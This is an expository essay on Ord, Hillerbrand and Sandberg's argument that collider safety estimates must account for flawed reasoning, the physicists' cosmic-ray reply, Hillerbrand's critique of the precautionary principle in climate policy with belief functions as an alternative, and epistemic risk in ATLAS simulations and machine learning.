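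Ord and colleagues consider this much stronger than a single argument, because each layer matters only if the ones before it have failed. The first two layers also reinforce each other. If the physics behind Hawking radiation is wrong, the process that removes charge probably fails too, so the black holes would stay charged and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would again count as evidence of safety. The third layer depends mostly on how matter behaves at some distance from the black hole, where physicists have tested their theories well. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found does not affect this layer, because people would still exist if white dwarfs had vanished. The layers aren't fully independent, though, because they share some assumptions, for instance about which particles cosmic rays consist of.

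### The LHC calculation

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability of disaster. Johnson reports that Mangano, in a 2008 talk at the Future of Humanity Institute, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. The chance of a mistake in the astrophysics behind that number must be far greater.

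Since there was no official estimate to correct, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the largest loss that society might accept. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If 1,000 expected deaths are acceptable, then

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000

and the product of the two probabilities must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They grant the physicists a P(not A) of one in 10,000, which they regard as generous. P(X | not A) then has to be below 0.15%. The table adds some other values.

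| Acceptable expected deaths | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster given a flaw must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 15% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00015% |

A limit of 1,000 deaths is lenient. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten for RHIC, and the calculation leaves out all future generations. Ord and colleagues say their numbers are only illustrations, but they found no plausible combination that would meet the limit without substantial further argument. They think it too bold to put P(X | not A) below 0.15% without a specific reason, since nobody has much idea of its value.

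The three layers may provide that reason. Ord and colleagues arrive at one in 10,000 by imagining a large sample of arguments and asking how many would contain any serious error. By that standard, a mistake about white dwarfs is a flaw, even though black holes would still have to avoid decay and lose their charge before they could threaten anyone. P(X | not A) should then be low. If the argument instead counts as flawed only when all three layers fail, P(X | not A) might be quite high, but P(not A) should be well below one in 10,000. Either way, Ord and colleagues give the layers little credit in their example, although they praise them a few pages earlier. Someone who gave the layers full credit could meet the limit of 1,000 deaths fairly easily, but a limit of one death would be much harder to meet.

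Ord and colleagues conclude only that the safety report should not be the last word. They ask for further work on both probabilities, on the acceptable death toll and on the value of future generations, by a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics. The Oxford Martin School, in its one-sentence summary, says instead that the article "concludes that the risks involved in the LHC are larger than the official estimates." The paper does not conclude this, and there was no official estimate for black holes. The stronger claim is closer to Ord's blog post from before the LHC's launch, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, where he says that the real chance is "clearly higher" than the stated odds. Ord wrote that post alone, so it shouldn't count as Hillerbrand's view.

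### The physicists' reply and the LHC's years of operation

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) give the strongest reply in CERN's official safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. About 10¹⁷ proton collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least as much energy have hit the Earth. The equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes has therefore already taken place on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ in the visible universe. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* summarises the point for the public: "Whatever the LHC will do, Nature has already done many times over".

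The cosmic-ray argument is strong because it doesn't require a correct theory of what the collisions produce. It bears directly on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues say nobody knows. If physicists are wrong about black holes made in colliders, they are presumably also wrong about those made by cosmic rays, and the stars are still there. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that collider products can be slower than cosmic-ray products, and cite Giddings and Mangano's work on dense stars to address this. Speed makes no difference to vacuum decay, where the problem is that nobody could survive to observe it. The remaining possibility is an unknown process that happens only with slow products and would leave no trace in dense stars. Nobody can rule that out completely, but there is no positive reason to believe in it.

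The reply would be more convincing if it had come from outsiders. At least four of the five people who wrote the report worked in CERN's theory division, and Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN never presented the group as independent. John Ellis later told *Physics World* that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". That view is reasonable if one finds the cosmic ray argument decisive, but Ord and colleagues' red team is meant to counter this attitude. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga played a similar role in 2008, when he argued that a danger from black holes had not been ruled out. Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but, according to Johnson, not all.

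The LHC first ran in 2008 and reached 13 trillion electronvolts, close to its design energy, in 2015. The Earth's survival refutes anyone who thought a quick disaster likely, but it hardly helps to choose between the positions that people seriously held. Even a one-in-a-million risk implies a 0.999999 probability of survival, which is almost the same as if there were no risk. Nobody would have lived to report any other result, either. Giddings and Mangano calculate that if space and time have six dimensions, a stable black hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so a few years without disaster are weak evidence against that scenario, and the white dwarfs are much better evidence.

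Collider measurements are more informative than survival. Ellis and colleagues report that the particles produced at RHIC fit a model in which they emerge from a furnace of about 1.6 trillion degrees, where a strangelet would be about as likely to form as an ice cube. Collisions between copper nuclei at RHIC also supported the Brookhaven review's assumption that collisions of iron are comparable with those of gold. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of testing.

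The LHC's early years also included a clear case of argument failure, though in engineering. A magnet broke apart during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The mistake also got through four engineering reviews, as Johnson recounts.

### Who has used the argument

Many early mentions of the paper simply cited it. Bruce Schneier (2009) reposted the abstract without comment on his security blog, in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*. The Kurzweil Library's *How do we know the LHC really is safe?* (2009), a digest of a *New Scientist* report, summarises the formula.

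Schneier's readers discussed the argument in more detail than he did. One pointed out that if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, and he publishes a paper saying that a pink unicorn won't impale him, his chance of being impaled is not one in 10,000. That is true, but Ord and colleagues don't make this mistake, since they multiply by P(X | not A). Another reader invented the "pencilet", a state of matter that turns the universe into pencils when someone drops a pencil fast enough. He assumed a 10⁻⁴ chance that physicists are wrong about it and a 10% chance that pencilets exist if they are, and claimed this meant millions of expected deaths, though his numbers give about 60,000. The parody works because the formula doesn't stop him from choosing 10%. A third reader observed that physicists had scrutinised the LHC safety papers far more closely than an average article, so general error rates may overstate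 P(not A). A fourth defended the paper, but added that the correction is large only if some reasonable alternative theory makes the disaster much more likely. That seems right, and the disagreement about the LHC is really about whether there is such a theory.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), which doesn't cite the paper. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and argues that anyone who knows how often programmers make mistakes should be much less confident than that. He considers the objection that a faulty model could just as well be too cautious. He answers that a flaw takes away the reason for leaving one's starting point, which is about 50% in a two-way election. By contrast, a ticket in a billion-ticket lottery starts with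 a one in a billion chance of winning, and a flaw in the reasoning gives no reason to favour that ticket.

Ord and colleagues give no rule for setting P(X | not A). Alexander proposes using the probability one would have given without the argument. An argument that is 99% likely to be sound can then lower the estimated risk by a factor of 100 at most, however small a risk the argument implies. He applies this to the cosmic-ray argument that some people had used to put the LHC's risk at around 10⁻²⁵.

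The rule is harder to apply to the LHC than to an election, because it is unclear what starting point to use. A reader commenting on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* objected that if the theory of microscopic black holes is nonsense, disaster becomes less likely, because the natural starting point is a universe without them. This is the best objection to the step from "the argument may fail" to "the risk is higher". According to Ellis and colleagues, the LHC has no chance of making black holes under ordinary general relativity. P(X | not A) therefore has to average over errors in the theories of extra dimensions, which would remove the danger, and errors about Hawking radiation, which would increase it.

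Johnson, a law professor, applies the argument to how a court should decide whether to stop a risky experiment. He gives three reasons why the court shouldn't rely on the usual calculation of probabilities. The first is that the experts have a stake in the experiment, and the second is that the calculation may need knowledge that only the experiment can supply. The third is Ord and colleagues' argument, which he quotes along with their error rates. He uses their upper retraction estimate of one article in a hundred, and a finding that about one statistical result in ten in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* is wrong. He infers that the upper limit on the LHC's risk must reflect a chance of roughly one in ten or one in a hundred that the safety assessment is mistaken.

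These rates are a poor guide to the LHC. Ord and colleagues say that the errors in the two journals were largely slips in rounding and copying, which rarely overturn a conclusion. Johnson also stops at P(not A). He concedes that a faulty assessment wouldn't make the LHC dangerous, but he doesn't estimate the risk that would remain, so his ceiling is far too high to guide a judge. His practical advice still holds because it needs no numbers. He wants courts to consider who made the assessment, what they stood to lose, how their community treats dissent and how complicated the reasoning is. The last of these lets a judge take account of the worry about the 30 steps, because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias.

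Writers on AI have mostly used Alexander's version of the argument. Two posts from 2026, *We made a map of the doom debate* and *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, link to his essay. On AI, the argument counts mainly against people who rely on a single line of reasoning to conclude that the chance of doom is one in a billion or that doom is nearly certain.

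## Uncertainty without numbers and how to decide under it

The physicists who assessed the colliders could offer a tiny probability or an argument that the danger was zero, but climate scientists often have no reliable probability for what a decision maker needs to know. Hillerbrand has written two papers about how to decide in that position. She wrote *Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2008) with the climate scientist Michael Ghil while she was at Oxford, and *Epistemic Uncertainties in Climate Predictions* (2009) alone, for a special issue of *Intergenerational Justice Review* titled *Climate Change and Intergenerational Justice*. The papers share much of their reasoning but differ on whether to use subjective probabilities where reliable ones are missing.

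### From emissions to human lives

Both papers start from the view that a warmer planet matters morally because of its effects on people, or on other beings that can suffer. Deciding what to do therefore requires a chain of three predictions, not just a forecast of, say, three degrees of warming. Emission scenarios describe how much greenhouse gas people will release. Climate models use those amounts to calculate temperature, rainfall and other features of the climate. Impact models, which mostly come from economics, then estimate how the changed climate affects the length and quality of human lives. Uncertainty in each prediction carries over into the next, and Hillerbrand and Ghil note that it compounds.

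The impact models seem to be the weakest. Most of them measure harm in money, discount future losses at a fairly arbitrary rate and ignore economic crashes. They also require a forecast of how people will live. Hillerbrand and Ghil borrow an example from Jesse Ausubel. In 1912 icebergs were a serious danger to travel between Europe and North America, and 1,513 people died when the *Titanic* hit one. Fifty years later, passengers were flying over the icebergs. Even a perfect forecast of the ice would have been a poor guide to the danger in 1962, because the danger also depended on the spread of aeroplanes.

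Scientists can quantify some of these doubts. The clearest account of which ones is in *Unsicherheiten in der Klimavorhersage als Herausforderung für die Entscheidungstheorie* (Hillerbrand 2009), the German version of her solo paper. If modellers don't know the exact value of a parameter, such as how much sunlight a certain kind of cloud reflects, or the exact state of the oceans at the start, they can run the model many times with different values and report the spread of the results. They can't do this for a causal mechanism missing from the model, either because nobody knows of it or because computers are too slow to represent it properly. The designers of Castle Bravo had this problem with lithium-7.

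In practice, the line between the two kinds of doubt is less sharp. One group's model may include a mechanism that another's leaves out. Comparing their results gives some idea of how much such omissions matter, but it can't reveal a mechanism that every group has missed.

Scientists have opinions about how far to trust a model. Hillerbrand and Ghil call these higher-order beliefs, beliefs about the theory, the method or the research group behind a result. Researchers pick them up by working in a field, much as people learn a language by speaking it. The two papers compare a scientific community to the language communities that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described. A modeller may distrust a certain statistical method because she has seen it go wrong, yet be unable to give outsiders a rule for when to distrust it. Hillerbrand holds that scientists can very rarely express such confidence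 as a number.

Her argument shows that expert confidence is hard to explain, but not that it can't be expressed as a number. An experienced forecaster may be unable to say why she expects rain and still put the chance at 70%. Anyone can then check whether it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives that forecast. Climate experts' long-range predictions can't be checked this way, because there will be only one twenty-second century and today's decisions can't wait for it. Hillerbrand makes a similar point when she says that the climate reacts too slowly to provide the data needed to correct a first guess.

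### The case against the strong precautionary principle

Hillerbrand does not think uncertainty is a reason to wait. By the time the harm is visible, it may be too late for an orderly response. But she rejects the strong precautionary principle as a guide to climate policy, even though it seems designed for such a case.

In the 2008 paper, she and Ghil take their version of the principle from the philosopher Hans Jonas. It requires people to abandon any action that might, for all they know, cause severe or irreversible harm. They object mainly that acting and not acting may both end badly. Greenhouse gas emissions may ruin the lives of future people, but ending them suddenly might keep poor countries poor. The principle then forbids both courses, unless harm people allow counts for less than harm they cause.

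This objection is strong against Jonas's version but much weaker against the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, because people can usually say which of two bad outcomes is worse. Hillerbrand and Ghil treat the two versions as one. When Hillerbrand examined the worst-outcome rule itself in 2009, she needed other objections.

One problem is that the rule ignores what people know about likelihood. Scientists can't say exactly how probable the worst climate scenario is, but they know that it is uncertain, whereas many people are certainly suffering now. If the worst case of climate change is worse than any other form of suffering, the rule requires societies to limit climate change no matter what else they sacrifice, even if people alive today go without water or food to prevent something that may never happen. Hillerbrand thinks anyone who sets aside the difference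 in likelihood should give an argument for doing so, and writes that she found none in the literature.

She also objects to treating climate change as the only problem. The economist Nicholas Stern had estimated that 1% of the world's output would be enough to avoid the main hazards of climate change, and Hillerbrand put that at 450 billion dollars a year. Water and sanitation for 80% of Africa's rural population by 2015 would have cost an estimated 1.3 billion dollars a year. These figures date from 2006 and 2007, and other economists disputed Stern's. The German version adds a 2009 estimate that would double the climate cost.

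The comparison counts less against climate protection than it seems to, because the water programme would have cost about as much per year as one day of the climate programme, and a government that wanted both could have paid for both. Hillerbrand assumes that societies will spend only a limited amount on altruistic causes, so that money for one has to come from another. This is plausible, but she gives no evidence that climate spending would displace spending on water. The comparison does support her more modest claim that someone has to explain why suffering from climate change should come before other suffering. She stresses that she is criticising the principle's use on global warming, and leaves open whether it works elsewhere.

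Defenders can meet many of these objections by restricting the principle. Hillerbrand loosely follows the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in reading it as a rule about worst outcomes, but she doesn't take up the conditions he placed on it in 2006. Gardiner, who adapted them from John Rawls, would use the rule only if decision makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose differently. The outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters.

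With these restrictions, Gardiner's principle would no longer require the traveller to take a taxi, because she has a reliable probability that her train will be late, one in ten thousand. Hillerbrand can hardly say that climate change fails the same test, because she herself insists that it lacks reliable probabilities. Her water example is still a problem for the principle, because the money could give someone without safe water much more than a small gain above an acceptable minimum. The principle therefore supports costly climate protection only if the cautious choice also leaves people alive today with a tolerable life, for instance because rich countries pay for it.

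### From subjective probabilities to belief functions

In 2008 Hillerbrand and Ghil saw no alternative to maximising expected utility, which at least lets people weigh gains and losses across countries and generations. Where observed frequencies were missing, they wanted to use subjective probabilities, and they mentioned two ways to make these less arbitrary. In a Delphi process, several experts give estimates and refine them over several rounds. In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen, and the prices serve as probabilities. But a market can't settle bets about the year 2100 in time to be useful, and experts who revise their estimates together may all overlook the same thing. Hillerbrand and Ghil also said that higher-order beliefs can rarely be expressed as a number, so they were asking experts for figures they doubted the experts had.

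Writing alone, Hillerbrand gave up this step. She argues that probabilities should be based on facts, and that for most effects of climate change there is no record of frequencies. Without one, the result would depend largely on the first guess. Giving every outcome the same probability, as the economist John Harsanyi did in his dispute with Rawls in the 1970s, would throw away what scientists do know about climate change. She concludes that ordinary expected utility doesn't work for this problem.

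Hillerbrand contrasts climate change with nuclear power, where she thinks probabilities have a reliable basis. In the German version, she says more cautiously that this holds at least in part. The caution is justified, because a reactor safety estimate also depends on an argument that may be flawed, as "Probing the Improbable" would suggest.

Hillerbrand gave up subjective probabilities but did not return to precaution. She points to methods that generalise expected utility. Her one example, in a footnote, is Glenn Shafer's work on belief functions. In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends such methods for risks from AI, where it considers ignorance a bigger problem than chance. It illustrates belief functions with a die. Suppose one face has a star, two are blank and nobody has seen the other three.

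- The belief in a star is 1/6, because the evidence guarantees a star on only one face.
- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because four faces could have one.
- The belief in no star is 2/6.

The two beliefs add up to only 1/2, and the other half remains uncommitted because of the three unseen faces. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so anyone who uses them must divide that half between star and no star.

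Now suppose a ticket pays 6 euros if a star comes up. It is worth between 1 and 4 euros, so it is a good buy at 50 cents and a bad one at 5 euros. At 2.50 euros, belief and plausibility don't determine whether the buyer should take it, and she needs a further rule about how cautious to be. If she looks only at the lower value, she brings back a mild form of precaution.

Hillerbrand proposes a division of labour instead of choosing such a rule. Politicians, moral philosophers and others would decide how good or bad the possible outcomes are, and experts on the forecasts would then weigh these outcomes, because they know how far to trust the predictions. This follows from her view that such knowledge comes from practice, but relying on it makes the experts' judgement hard for others to check. Hillerbrand and Ghil had seen this danger and wanted philosophers and sociologists of science to act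 as a watchdog. Hillerbrand adds that someone must first settle what the decision is about, for example whether it concerns only emissions or energy supply as a whole, and she regards this as a task for ethics.

A Bayesian, who expresses every doubt as a subjective probability and revises it as evidence comes in, would reply that people have to choose anyway. The traveller who boards the train on the new railway line acts as if her chance of missing the flight were below 12.5%, whether or not she names a figure. Refusing to settle on a probability can also cost money. Suppose someone offers the star ticket for 2.50 euros, and then offers a second ticket at the same price that pays 6 euros if no star comes up. The second ticket is worth between 2 and 5 euros. A person who buys only when the lower value covers the price will refuse both tickets, although together they cost 5 euros and are certain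 to pay 6. Anyone with a definite probability would buy at least one, because she values the two tickets at 6 euros in total, so at least one must be worth 3 euros or more to her.

Hillerbrand could answer that a probability implied by a choice is not knowledge of the risk. One government might put the chance of a climate disaster at 1% and another at 20%, and each could be consistent. She seems right, because the Bayesian's tickets show only that inconsistent probabilities can lose money. Still, analysts can try both 1% and 20% and see whether the best policy changes. If it doesn't, the lack of a reliable figure hardly matters for the decision.

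### The tension with "Probing the Improbable"

Hillerbrand complains in the Intergenerational Justice Review that the precautionary principle neglects suffering that is certain. In a footnote, she writes that this argument "needs refinement" when the worst case is "a singular event like the end of human life on Earth", and she refers readers to "Probing the Improbable". She doesn't say what the refinement would be. A likely reason is that extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing and leave nobody to recover, so even a small chance of it might outweigh certain suffering now.

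According to the same footnote, current knowledge seems to exclude such an end for climate change. This is an odd remark to make alongside a reference to "Probing the Improbable", which argues that the reasoning used to rule out a catastrophe may itself be flawed.

The two papers, which date from the same period, have a larger conflict. In her solo paper, Hillerbrand denies that subjective probabilities can capture doubts about whether a climate model is missing a mechanism. A missing mechanism is one way for an argument to fail, and in the paper with Ord and Sandberg she puts numbers on both the chance and the consequences of a flaw in an argument.

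Part of the conflict disappears because the chance of a flaw, P(not A), has some basis in frequencies, such as retraction rates, which is roughly what Hillerbrand asks of a probability. Even a rough figure for it is enough to show that one in a billion is too precise to trust. But there is no such record for P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw, so any figure for it is the sort of guess she rejects in the climate case.

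Belief functions would let her drop that guess, though neither paper tries this. Suppose an argument is 99.9% likely to be sound and, if sound, implies a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. If nobody knows anything about the case in which the argument fails, the belief in catastrophe is about one in a billion and its plausibility about one in a thousand. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected toll ranges from about 6.5 deaths to 6.5 million. That range describes the ignorance fairly, but it doesn't settle whether to switch on a collider. Settling that would require guessing P(X | not A) after all, or deciding how cautious to be.

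### Epistemic risk in simulation and machine learning

In later work Hillerbrand has looked at where errors enter research, especially when scientists rely on computers. In *Order out of Chaos?* (2012), on particle physics, she warns that a simulation method can be successful in applications without being correct. From 2016 to 2024 she ran a DFG-funded project on the ATLAS detector at the LHC with Gregor Schiemann and Christian Zeitnitz. According to the DFG's summary, *The impact of computer simulations on the epistemic status of LHC data*, the group argued that simulations in particle physics are a poorer source of knowledge than laboratory experiments but often better in practice than theoretical arguments. It also found the simulations at ATLAS no more opaque than other ways of gaining knowledge.

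The project later expanded to include machine learning. People write the model behind a simulation, whereas a learning program finds patterns in data, and it is often harder to see how it reached its result. The DFG summary links the epistemic risks of simulation to modelling choices and those of deep learning to the formation of concepts. For instance, a network might learn to sort collisions by a quirk of the detector unrelated to the physics. The University of Wuppertal's project page, *The impact of computer simulations and machine learning on the epistemic status*, lists a two-page paper on the subject by J. Schweer, Paul Grünke and Hillerbrand, "Beyond Opacity" (2021).

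The project also led to "Ahead of Evidence" (2025), which Hillerbrand wrote with Marianne van Panhuys, her doctoral student and the paper's first author. The paper examines the ATLAS team's search for collisions that produce four top quarks, a rare process predicted by the Standard Model. The team published the search in 2020. Philosophers have long discussed inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on the evidence. Van Panhuys and Hillerbrand argue that other epistemic risks arise earlier, while researchers are still producing the evidence.

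In *Beyond the Risk of Error*, a talk that draws on the paper, Van Panhuys (2025) goes through the choices in the ATLAS search. The physicists had to choose among rival models of how quarks turn into particles that a detector can register. They had to decide which decay products to look for, and to simulate other processes that leave similar traces. They also had to decide how strictly to select events, since a strict selection discards real four-quark events and a loose one lets in more events from other processes. Some choices cause problems only later. For example, the choice of decay products affects which errors can occur during selection.

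Comparing the results of two rival quark models quantifies part of the uncertainty, but not the part due to any mechanism missing from both. The same is true of climate models. The case study gives no reason to think that the ATLAS result is wrong. As van Panhuys presents it, the framework shows where errors can enter, but finding out how often they do would require other evidence.

This work also poses a problem for the division of labour that Hillerbrand proposed in 2009. Choosing between a strict and a loose selection requires judging which mistake would be worse. If experts make such judgements while still producing the evidence, politicians and philosophers can't supply all the values separately. Hillerbrand had already conceded in 2009 that scientific and moral assessment can't be fully separated in impact models, and "Ahead of Evidence" extends the problem to an experiment in basic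 physics.

One response is to have more people examine the choices. *Inductive risk meets engineering risk* (van Panhuys and Jadreškić 2026), which Hillerbrand did not co-write, describes how technical reviews at ATLAS let researchers deliberate together about detector design. Such reviews make a project less dependent on one expert's judgement, but they can fail, as the engineering reviews of the faulty LHC magnet did.
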